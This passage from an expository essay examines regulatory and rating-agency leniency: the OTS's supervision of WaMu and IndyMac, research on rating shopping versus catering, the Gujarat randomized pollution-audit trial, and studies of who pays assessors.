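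The OTS took no enforcement action over WaMu's safety and soundness until the bank began to lose money, and even then only informal action, which the public does not see. In March 2008 it required WaMu's board to pass a resolution to deal with the problems behind the downgrade, but the board's resolution covered only the bank's short-term need for cash. In September the OTS and WaMu signed a memorandum of understanding that set deadlines for correcting everything the examiners had found. WaMu failed the same month. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a joint report by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, concluded that the OTS should have followed its own policies and taken formal action much sooner. It also found that the OTS had relied largely on WaMu's own system to track whether the bank was fixing its problems.

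The OTS resisted the FDIC as well. Every year from 2005 to 2008, the FDIC asked to send its own examiners to WaMu. Under a 2002 interagency agreement, it first had to show that the bank's condition was risky or deteriorating. One way to show this was a rating of 3 or worse combined with too little capital, so the OTS's rating of 2 helped keep the FDIC out. The inspectors called the agreement circular because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky WaMu was. The OTS eventually let the examiners in but limited the home loan files they could review.

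In 2008 the FDIC wanted to lower WaMu's rating to 4, and the OTS agreed only on 18 September, a week before it closed the thrift. The rating affected WaMu's deposit insurance premiums, which the FDIC had to base on the OTS's ratings and on capital levels. A special credit from Congress reduced the bill further, and WaMu paid about $51 million of the $216 million the FDIC charged it between March 2007 and June 2008.

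National Mortgage News' *WaMu Policing Slammed in Senate Hearing* reports that Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation, accused the OTS of treating WaMu as a "constituent" and fighting a turf war with the FDIC. Reich, the OTS director, had himself used the phrase "largest constituent" for WaMu in an email. The word is revealing because constituents can vote a politician out, much as WaMu could take its charter elsewhere. But it does not prove that Reich or his examiners kept the rating at 2 to protect the fees.

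Other emails suggest a more ordinary reason. In one released by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an OTS official wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" WaMu, since its problems had not yet led to serious losses. Supervisors who wait for losses will act too late regardless of who pays them, though fees may also have made the OTS more willing to wait.

### IndyMac and AIG

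IndyMac, a California thrift, came close to losing its well-capitalised status in early 2008. It relied heavily on deposits gathered by brokers, and without that status it would have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking them. Its parent company put in $18 million in May. The Treasury's auditors later found that a senior OTS official had allowed IndyMac to count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which preserved its status on paper. OTS had therefore changed a result it was supposed to check, although the auditors did not establish that fees were the reason. IndyMac failed in July, using up 24 percent of the insurance fund, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General.

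The insurance company AIG came under OTS supervision when it bought a small thrift in 1999, because the OTS supervised any company that owned one. According to ProPublica, the OTS also supervised General Electric, General Motors and parts of several investment banks. An AIG subsidiary sold credit default swaps, which were contracts to cover other firms' losses on securities, and these brought AIG close to collapse in September 2008. The OTS official who oversaw AIG admitted that he had missed the danger. Owning a thrift may have been an easy way to get a lenient supervisor, but AIG could also have had commercial reasons to own one. The OTS was built to examine home lenders and might have misunderstood the swaps even if it had been strict.

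### How much the OTS was to blame

Reich's defence, as reported in the Center for Responsible Lending's *The Second S&L Scandal*, was that a housing crisis had struck institutions whose business was housing. Thrifts typically had to keep 65 percent of their assets in mortgages and related investments, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, so a fall in house prices would have hurt them under any supervisor. But their charters did not require them to make option ARMs or to lend without proof of income. WaMu had been a home lender for decades before it adopted its high-risk strategy.

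When the OTS closed WaMu, it emphasised that depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion since mid-September and that the thrift had still met the standard for a well-capitalised institution. On this account, WaMu failed because of a run in the worst month of the crisis. But depositors had reasons to withdraw their money. WaMu had lost $3.2 billion in the second quarter alone, and rumours about its condition were spreading. A bank can also look well capitalised for some time if it has not yet recorded all the losses it will make.

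Discussing the dispute with the FDIC, Reich told the Senate that the law made the OTS responsible for WaMu as its primary federal regulator. He added that, as a former FDIC official, he understood better than most why that agency needed to take part. Rymer found that the FDIC had the power to take its own enforcement action against WaMu but chose not to because the procedure was cumbersome.

Lenders under every other agency got into trouble too. In 2005 examiners compared six companies that together had made almost half of the country's mortgages the year before. WaMu was the only thrift. The other five, Bank of America, Citigroup, Countrywide, National City and Wells Fargo, all had parent companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. An official who saw the results told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that they showed a rapid increase in "very risky loans." The Federal Reserve does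 not depend on fees from the banks it examines, yet it responded with guidance that banks did not have to follow.

Inspectors general must review any failure that costs the insurance fund a large amount, and they have not faulted the OTS alone. By April 2010 Thorson's office had completed eight reviews of OTS thrifts and nine of OCC banks. He told the Senate that both agencies had often spotted the warning signs but failed to act in time. The FDIC's inspector general had finished 58 reviews of banks supervised by the FDIC and had 34 more in progress.

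These counts can mislead, however. The FDIC supervised several thousand banks and the OTS fewer than a thousand thrifts, so one would expect more failures under the FDIC. But WaMu alone held 55 percent of the $556 billion in assets at the 163 institutions that Rymer lists as having failed in the crisis. That total leaves out Citigroup and other large banks that the government rescued or that merged before failing. The OTS looks either no worse than the other agencies or much worse, depending on what one counts.

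People who had dealt with several regulators thought the OTS was more lenient. Ronald Cathcart, WaMu's chief risk officer from 2006 to 2008, had worked at banks under a Canadian regulator and under the OCC. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the OTS was "much more light-handed than I was used to." As a risk officer at a failed bank, Cathcart had an obvious reason to blame the regulator, but his account agrees with what Countrywide's staff wrote privately two years before the crash, when they had no failure to excuse.

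The OCC depended on fees just as the OTS did, yet it took a stricter line on appraisals. It then lost Countrywide. Fees alone can't explain why the two agencies behaved differently, so the beliefs of the people in charge must have mattered. But a strict agency that depends on fees can lose income to a lenient one, which is the pressure Burns had warned about.

As with Colonial, Vineyard and Silverton, investigators chose these companies because they had collapsed or nearly collapsed, so the documents cannot show how often lenient supervision ended in failure, or how many lenders joined the OTS for that leniency. Granja and Leuz found that supervision tightened after the OTS closed. This is better evidence that the agency had been lenient in general, because it covers the thrifts that survived.

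### Changing regulators since 2009

The agencies' July 2009 statement on conversions only set out what they expected of one another. Congress made part of it law a year later in section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act.

Under section 612, a bank or federal thrift generally may not change its charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding about a significant supervisory matter. It can still convert if the new supervisor sends the current one a plan for dealing with the problem and the current one does not object within 30 days. A troubled bank's current supervisor therefore has close to a veto. The current supervisor must also tell the new one about any investigation that it expects to end in such an order.

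This duty to pass on information might have helped with Vineyard Bank, where the OCC said it had not known about some of the previous supervisors' actions. Section 612 would probably not have stopped Countrywide, because the company's 2006 dispute was about how to choose appraisers and whether the Federal Reserve might restrict option ARMs, and such a disagreement does not block a conversion. WaMu, too, could probably have left until October 2007, when the OTS issued a formal order about the bank's anti-money-laundering controls. The agency's repeated findings about WaMu's lending would not have stopped it, because they led to no order or memorandum until September 2008. The section restrains a bank only after its supervisor has issued an order or memorandum, so a bank that expects one has a reason to leave early.

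Congress also closed the OTS. In July 2011 the OCC took over supervision of its federal thrifts, the FDIC its state-chartered thrifts, and the Federal Reserve the companies that owned thrifts. A company can no longer avoid the Federal Reserve by buying a small thrift, as AIG had done. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations urged the OCC to finish dismantling the OTS. The thrift charter survived, but the OCC has since merged many of its rules for thrifts, including the licensing rules, with those for national banks in *Integration of National Bank and Federal Savings Association Regulations*. In 2018 Congress let thrifts with up to $20 billion of assets operate much like national banks without converting.

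Banks can still choose between national and state charters, and some recent conversions have been to national ones. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved the conversion of three state trust companies that deal in digital assets (BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos) to national trust banks, which hold and manage assets for customers but do not take insured deposits. A national charter lets a firm operate across the country under one main supervisor, much the same advantage Countrywide claimed in 2006. Bankers' associations had objected that such firms would get the standing of a national bank without meeting all the requirements of a full one.

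How much section 612 restrains banks will depend on how often supervisors take enforcement action. In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a definition of "unsafe or unsound" practices. If it leads examiners to issue fewer orders, more banks with unresolved problems will be free to change supervisors.

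## What the ratings of mortgage securities and bonds show

Unlike bank supervisors, rating agencies publish their ratings, so economists can check thousands of them against how the securities later performed. Most of this research concerns securities made from mortgages and other loans. A bank puts the loans into a pool and sells claims on the payments in slices called tranches, which rank in order of priority. If a $100 million pool has a top tranche of $80 million, the owners of the lower tranches bear the first $20 million of losses before the top tranche loses anything. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security of this kind whose pool often consists of tranches from other securities. Typically 70 to 85 percent of a deal is rated AAA, so an agency can favour an issuer by accepting a larger AAA tranche.

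These ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in those two years, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. The average downgrade in 2008 was 5.8 notches. In the recession of 2000–2001, Moody's downgraded more than 30 percent of corporate bonds at least once, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. The agencies' models underestimated the risk that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. Honest agencies that shared this faulty assumption would all have been wrong, so the scale of the collapse doesn't prove that issuers shopped for ratings or that agencies catered to them.

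Economists who looked for causes other than honest error reached different conclusions. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches with a single rating, as one would expect if issuers had hidden other agencies' worse ratings. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found instead that AAA tranches of CDOs did worse if both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had rated them than if only one had. Each agency also seemed to loosen its standards when the other's assumptions were laxer.

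### One rating or two

Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches that formed the pools of 534 CDOs from 2005 to 2007, and compared each tranche's first rating with its rating in January 2008. Among tranches of the same type and period, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, which is consistent with shopping. For tranches first rated AAA the difference was 13.8 points, though it was smaller and statistically insignificant with a different comparison group. Tranches with more ratings also differed in type and age, and without adjusting for this, the downgrade rate rose with the number of ratings, from 13 percent for tranches with one to 16 percent for those with two and 22 percent for those with three.

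Tranches that only S&P had rated did worst, and an episode from December 2005 suggests why. S&P's model for CDOs made of company debt treated defaults in different industries as unrelated. Issuers could therefore get the rating they wanted with a thinner cushion against losses than other agencies required, without anyone at S&P bending a rule. When S&P updated its method, it put 35 tranches from 18 deals on its watch list. No other agency had rated 14 of those deals, and Mark Adelson, an analyst at Nomura Securities, thought their issuers had probably shopped for ratings.

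Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that shopping explains the whole collapse, because more than 80 percent of the tranches they studied had two or three ratings. Griffin and colleagues found even fewer signs of missing ratings among 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, whose AAA tranches were worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P both rated about 85 percent of this debt. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave the AAA rating to 96 percent by value.

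Griffin and colleagues then looked at events of default, which occur when a deal breaks a condition of its contract, such as a requirement that its income cover interest. With controls for year and type of loan, the odds of such an event for deals rated by only one of the two agencies were about 28 percent of the odds for deals rated by both. Some of the deals rated by only one of the two also had a rating from Fitch, the third large agency. When they counted ratings from all three agencies, as Benmelech and Dlugosz had, the odds for deals with a single rating were about an eighth of those for deals with two.

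Both findings can be true because they concern different securities at different dates. Benmelech and Dlugosz followed the tranches that went into CDOs, at every grade, while Griffin and colleagues followed the AAA tranches of the CDOs themselves. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data stop in January 2008 and so cover only the start of the collapse, whereas Griffin and colleagues had ratings up to June 2010. Moody's made about 8,100 downgrades in 2007 and almost 36,900 in the first nine months of 2008. The outcomes also differ. A downgrade is the agency's own decision, and an agency that inflated a rating to please a client might be slow to lower it, while an event of default leaves much less room for opinion.

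The poor record of deals with two ratings is evidence that shopping is not the whole explanation, but it does not establish catering. Catering by both agencies would make a second AAA rating worthless, but it would not explain why deals with two ratings did worse than deals with one. Griffin and colleagues suggest that issuers may have pushed to get two ratings for their marginal deals, or sold such deals to less sophisticated investors. Either would be a selection effect. Only one AAA tranche in nine had a single rating, so the deals with one rating may have been unusual. The difference in defaults came from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. Among earlier deals, those with two ratings did about as well as the others, or slightly better.

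### Ratings that nobody published

These figures exclude ratings that issuers sought and then rejected. A single published rating may mean that a second agency refused AAA, that the issuer never asked a second agency, or that it thought another rating was not worth the money. Only the first case involves a hidden rating, and published data do not show which case applies.

Issuers can sometimes shop for a rating without hiding any others. Efing and Hau (2013), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, point out that as agencies made their methods public, issuers could work out which agency would be most favourable and approach only that one. Even a complete record of the ratings issuers bought would miss this kind of shopping. Such shopping would also weaken the remedy in Bolton and colleagues' model, which is to make issuers publish all the ratings they pay for.

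Two matching AAA ratings can also conceal a dispute. Bankers often stayed in close contact with agencies' analysts and could choose what to tell one agency about another's likely decision. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to say no to just one particularly questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. The published record contains those two ratings but not Moody's refusal. Benmelech and Dlugosz add that an issuer negotiating with two agencies can threaten to use only one of them, so that both relax their standards and both ratings appear.

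### Adjustments beyond the agencies' models

To look for catering more directly, Griffin and colleagues collected both agencies' assumptions about 716 CDOs. Each agency estimated how likely the loans in a pool were to default and how strongly the defaults would be correlated, then used a model to calculate the largest tranche that qualified for AAA. On average, the two agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by 30 percent and their correlations by 57 percent. When Griffin and colleagues put both sets of assumptions into S&P's model, the resulting AAA tranches differed by an average of 6 percent of the deal.

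Yet the agencies nearly always gave AAA to the same tranche, so at least one of them must often have departed from its model. Griffin and colleagues call this an adjustment. If an agency's model allows an AAA tranche of 70 percent of the deal and the actual AAA tranche is 80 percent, the adjustment is 10 percentage points. When Moody's model allowed 10 points more than S&P's, S&P's adjustment was about 7 points higher. In the reverse case, Moody's adjustment was about 3.5 points higher.

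Part of this pattern could arise even if neither agency paid attention to the other. Suppose issuers always made the AAA tranche 80 percent of the deal, whatever the models allowed. If S&P's model then gave a strict result, S&P's adjustment would be large and Moody's would tend to look generous by comparison. Griffin and colleagues control for S&P's own estimate of the deal's risk, which removes much of this problem for S&P but not for Moody's.

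A more demanding test of catering is whether an agency adjusts only when its rival is laxer, since an agency that is already more lenient is under little pressure to adjust. Moody's adjustments fit this pattern. They rose by almost 6 points for every 10 points by which S&P's assumptions about the loans were more favourable than Moody's, and hardly changed when S&P's were less favourable. S&P's adjustments followed Moody's assumptions whether Moody's was laxer or stricter. Griffin and colleagues think this is because bankers usually designed deals to fit Moody's model, and S&P's adjustments reflected that design. But S&P might also have had information outside its model that brought it closer to Moody's view.

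Deals with larger adjustments tended to be downgraded more, although they should have held up well if that information had been good. An S&P adjustment that was one standard deviation larger was associated with 93 percent higher odds of a worse downgrade by S&P. For Moody's, the increase was between 32 and 42 percent. Where S&P had originally thought the loans riskier than Moody's did, it also tended to downgrade the deal further than Moody's did. Honest overoptimism about a deal would produce some of the same results, but it doesn't easily explain why Moody's adjusted upward mainly when S&P's assumptions were laxer.

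John Griffin and Dragon Tang had already studied S&P alone in a 2012 paper, which Griffin and colleagues summarise. Griffin and Tang found that S&P's adjustments beyond its main model grew between 2004 and 2007, and that legitimate reasons, such as the quality of a CDO's manager, could not explain them. The adjustments were larger where the model allowed little AAA debt, and deals with larger upward adjustments later did worse.

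A companion study, Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compares two departments of a single agency. One dealt with the investment banks and set the first rating, and the other monitored deals afterwards using the same model. Among the 355 CDOs that the monitors reported on within 180 days of the first rating, they judged the pool's credit quality to be at least one notch worse than the first department had for 37 percent, and at least one notch better for 10 percent. They also assumed a correlation between defaults that was about 15 percent higher. By the monitors' figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had an AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for AAA, and the agency does not seem to have acted on this.

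This looks like catering, because the more optimistic department was the one that dealt with clients. But shopping could also produce such a gap. If issuers reject agencies whose first estimates are low, the published deals will include many for which the analysts happened to be too optimistic, and a second look will be less favourable on average. Shopping cannot explain why the agency would ignore the second look. Changes in the pool between the two reports could also explain the gap, but it remained for CDOs whose pools were full or nearly full at the first rating.

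### Better ratings for bigger clients

If agencies favor clients to keep their business, the clients that bring the most business should get the best ratings. Efing and Hau tested this on 726 European deals from 1999 to 2011. They first turned each agency's ratings of a deal into a single number, the extra interest that investors would normally demand for debt with those ratings. For example, if half of a deal is rated A, for which investors want an extra 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and half is rated BBB, for which they want 78, the deal's figure is the average, 52.2. If an agency instead rated the second half BBB+, for which investors want 71.8, the figure would be 49.1.

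Issuers that gave an agency more business got ratings from it that implied lower interest spreads. An increase of two standard deviations in that business was associated with a reduction of 9 basis points, or 75 percent, in the implied spread. On a deal of €1 billion, this would save the issuer €900,000 a year if investors took the ratings at face value. Efing and Hau controlled for the share of loans in arrears nine months after the deal and for lasting differences between issuers, so better loans are not an obvious explanation. The advantage was twice as large for the riskiest tenth of deals, where a better rating saves the issuer more.

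The advantage was statistically significant only in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, which fits Bolton and colleagues' model. In the same years, deals with one rating had better ratings than deals with several. Efing and Hau take this as a sign that issuers were also hiding unfavourable ratings.

The link between business and ratings might be partly due to shopping. An issuer that finds one agency's method favorable to its deals will take more deals there, so the agency will get more business from that issuer and give it higher ratings without relaxing any standard. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) cites 2009 research by Faltin-Traeger in which frequent issuers tended to return to agencies that had given them higher ratings. Efing and Hau's data show which issuers got better ratings, but can't fully distinguish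 agencies rewarding loyal clients from issuers returning to a lenient agency.

### What investors noticed

American data also show an advantage for large issuers. The economists He, Qian and Strahan found in 2012 that mortgage securities from larger issuers got more favourable ratings and later performed worse. Investors had demanded higher yields on these securities from the start, which suggests they partly allowed for the generous ratings. Efing and Hau suggest that large issuers' securities may instead have been more exposed to a general slump, a risk that investors care about but ratings are not meant to measure.

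Investors were also wary of securities with few ratings. Griffin and colleagues report that He, Qian and Strahan found yields on mortgage tranches below AAA were 7 to 9 percent higher with one rating than with three. In 2016 the same three economists argued that a tranche with one rating is more likely to have less favourable ratings that the issuer did not disclose, according to Karimov and colleagues. Buyers of AAA CDO debt seem to have suspected something similar, since they wanted about 5 basis points more if only one of the two main agencies had rated a deal.

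That suspicion gave issuers a reason to get a second AAA rating. Griffin and colleagues calculate that a yield just 4 basis points lower added about $1.5 million to the price of a typical deal's AAA debt, while a rating cost about $500,000. Investors were in effect paying for protection against hidden ratings. They got little protection against catering, because yields at issue did not reflect the agencies' adjustments. This is understandable, since an adjustment inside an agency's calculations is much harder to see than a missing rating.

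Kronlund found evidence of shopping in the simpler corporate bond market too, along with the higher return that Sangiorgi and Spatt's model implies. Investors in mortgage securities rated below AAA also fit that model fairly well. Buyers of AAA securities look more like the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model, at least with respect to catering.

### Ratings since the crisis

The rating agencies argued that their errors were confined to securitised products and came from complexity. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested this on ordinary company loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line with such a clause. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have added a basis point to its interest rate, or up to $225,000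 a year. An agency that judged only Disney's finances would ignore this difference.

Herpfer and Maturana followed 1,988 such loans to 510 companies, made between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.6 percent chance of a downgrade. When a downgrade would have raised the loan's interest rate by about 12 basis points more (one standard deviation), that chance was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a quarter. The effect was larger when they compared the same loan at different times, and when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate. They found no effect for loans whose rate depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings.

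This is some of the best evidence for catering. The borrower has already chosen its agencies and the rating is already public, so shopping before the loan began cannot easily explain why an agency later hesitates at one step on the scale and not at another. The motive is less certain, because an agency might hold back to avoid adding to a struggling company's costs, without thinking of its own fees. Herpfer and Maturana answer that agencies were more lenient with clients that were more profitable for them. But one of their two measures of profitability is whether the company is rated below investment grade, and such companies are also the most fragile. The other, the volume of a company's recent borrowing, did not give a significant result when they compared each loan only with itself.

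Banks that made these loans seem to have known about the problem. The spread they charged over the benchmark rate was about 6 percent higher when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell such loans, and sold them faster. Most of the buyers were funds that know less about borrowers than banks do, and a year after the loan began, the extra yield had fallen significantly. Less informed investors therefore appear to bear more of the cost of inflated ratings.

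S&P and Moody's later reached settlements with the US Department of Justice over their ratings of mortgage securities and promised to protect the quality of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements reduced catering in the loan market, where the agencies' behaviour was largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

Karimov and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about catering in European securitisation, but they used a different measure, the yields on 12,469 tranches from 1998 to 2018. During that period the European Union began to require at least two ratings for such securities. Before the reforms, investors demanded a higher yield when all the agencies gave a tranche the same rating, apparently because they suspected the agencies of matching one another's ratings. After the reforms, they no longer did. Karimov and colleagues mention a similar American study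 of 622 CDO tranches, in which Owlett and Yu (2016) found that catering had diminished since the crisis while shopping had persisted.

Yields reflect what investors believed, and investors can stop worrying about catering even if agencies continue to cater. Identical ratings are also weak evidence of catering, since two honest agencies will often agree about a simple pool of car loans. Karimov and colleagues accept that they cannot tell how much of the change came from the new rules rather than the shock of the crisis. They still found signs of shopping among tranches with fewer published ratings, and an issuer with the two required ratings can still withhold a third. Buyers of AAA tranches, who had overlooked the agencies' adjustments before the crisis, continued to rely heavily on ratings after it.

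## What changes when someone else picks or pays the assessor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat in which about half of 473 industrial plants lost the right to hire their own pollution auditors. The four economists were able to change who chose and paid the auditors and measure the result, while economists who study mortgage ratings have to guess what the agencies would have decided if issuers had not been paying them.

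### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court decided that government inspections were failing to control pollution and ordered yearly audits of plants with a high potential for pollution. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler fumes, and report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

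The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate from the board every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, but the plant chose the next auditor.

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees (then around $800). Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the business said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required readings. The board thought the reports useless and hardly looked at them. The plants went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never acted on the results.

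For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules, while 240 carried on as before. Each plant in the first group had to use an auditor they assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the economists had raised. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called backchecks.

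In the second year, the economists added a bonus for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. Average pay therefore stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also backchecked some plants that had hired their own auditors. The table combines the economists' estimates for all pollutants at that point.

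| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the backcheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

When plants hired their own auditors, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between three quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the backchecks. A made-up reading just under the limit gets the plant a pass without attracting attention. Some of these plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which makes sense if the auditors never measured anything. Assigned auditors still put 39 percent of their readings in this range, compared with 14 percent of the backchecks, so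 some were probably still inventing numbers.

Random assignment of plants rules out the selection effect that complicates most research on banks. More honest auditors might still have volunteered for the new scheme, but many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so the terms of the job must have changed what these firms reported.

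### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent and applies that figure to both air and water pollution. But the journal article reports that most of the reduction was in water pollution, and that the reduction in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

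The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues prefer the higher, uncapped estimate because those plants also had high readings at other times, so the extreme readings were probably real.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from plants far above the limit, which the board was much more likely to punish. When its own inspectors found a reading of up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity or water less than 10 percent of the time. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time. Honest reports therefore gave the worst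 polluters a good reason to clean up, but gave other plants little reason to. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the same reform might have made reports accurate without reducing pollution.

### Which part of the package mattered

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking away the plants' choice of auditor. Every plant in the first group got an assigned auditor, central payment and backchecks together, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

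The economists also expected each part to work poorly alone. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Backchecks do little if plants can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency will keep attracting clients. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill will still skip the measurements.

There is some evidence about individual parts. Pollution readings from assigned auditors had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors hired by plants also became more accurate soon after a backcheck at one of their clients. Both results suggest that auditors report more honestly when someone checks their work, but neither bears on who should choose or pay them. Frequent checks and bonuses might have achieved most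 of the improvement even if plants had kept their choice, though the economists' reasoning about reputation makes this doubtful.

Higher pay probably did not work simply by making auditors richer. The flat fee was about 21,000 rupees more than plants usually paid, but the economists estimate that proper visits and laboratory tests cost an auditor an extra 26,000. Audit firms working under both sets of rules also did not improve at the plants that hired them, though they should have if extra income had made them more honest.

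Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warn that the engineering colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check. For more complicated work, such as auditing a large company's accounts, they suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time, because learning a client's books takes time.

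### Emissions tests and nearby rivals

Vehicle emissions tests offer evidence about the effect of the number of competing assessors. Some American states test cars at their own facilities, but most let drivers choose among private garages. A driver wants to pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people.

Bennett et al. (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The second result helps explain the first, since a garage risks losing more business by failing cars when customers can easily go elsewhere.

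The economist Thomas Hubbard had found similar behaviour among drivers in California. In a 2002 article, he estimated that they were about 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Drivers also considered how often a garage failed other people's cars.

None of these garages had a customer as important to it as Washington Mutual was to its regulator, because one driver's fee is a tiny part of a garage's income. An overseer without a dominant client can still feel pressure to be lenient if its customers talk to each other or remember how their last test went.

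Bennett et al. expect leniency to be a bigger problem where garages cannot compete on price. That is plausible, because a garage that can't offer a cheaper test can still offer an easier one. But in Gujarat, fierce price competition among auditors made the problem worse, since the easiest way to offer a cheap audit was to skip the measurements.

The number of nearby garages is not random, though. Garages cluster in busy places, where the cars may also be newer or in better repair. This difference in cars is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because garages with more rivals also lose more of the customers they fail, but the emissions data cannot rule it out as firmly as a trial could.

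### When Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. In between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference in who paid to study how S&P's ratings changed when it started charging issuers.

While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. An increase in the safety of the bonds would not explain why the difference disappeared, since it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

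The increase was also limited to bonds where S&P had more reason to be generous, because it could expect a higher fee or because the bond was lower quality. This looks like rating catering. It is hard to explain as rating shopping, because one agency changed its fees and the economists could compare its ratings with another's.

A more favourable explanation is that S&P's ratings rose because it had learned more about the companies. An agency that works for the issuer can see the company's private plans and accounts, while one that works for investors may have to rely on public information. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that after Moody's and S&P started charging issuers, they became better and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors.

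Private information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, so Bonsall's explanation works best if S&P had been too cautious about companies it knew little about. That could account for the increase among weaker bonds, which are harder for outsiders to judge. It is a less convincing explanation for the link with fees, unless the bonds with higher fees were also more complicated.

Both effects may have been present, since an agency could use better information to rank bonds by risk more accurately and still rate a few profitable clients too highly. The 1970s were also an easy test for issuer-pays, because ordinary company bonds were fairly simple and the agencies had long track records to protect. Bonsall's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that issuer payment always makes ratings worse, but it offers little reassurance about the inflated CDO ratings of 2006.

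### A rival that issuers could hire

For decades, Moody's and S&P dominated the American ratings business, and politicians often called for more competition. Competition increased when Fitch grew into a serious third agency. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened to the two older agencies' ratings as Fitch gained business.

Ratings went up, but they corresponded less closely to the yields investors demanded and were worse at predicting which companies would default. Without this fall in accuracy, the higher ratings could have meant that the companies were sounder or that the agencies had been too strict before.

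Issuers of corporate bonds had little room to shop between these two agencies, so the increase in their ratings suggests catering. An issuer could not easily do without Moody's, but it could give some of its business to Fitch.

The weak point is that Fitch did not gain business at random. It may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in ways that also affected ratings. For example, if Fitch expanded mainly in industries where companies were taking on new kinds of debt, ratings there might have become less accurate even without Fitch. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) addresses this problem in a re-examination of the same market.

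The effect of competition also seems to depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did so. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient itself, so the older agencies did not simply copy it. The study also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

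### A rival that investors paid

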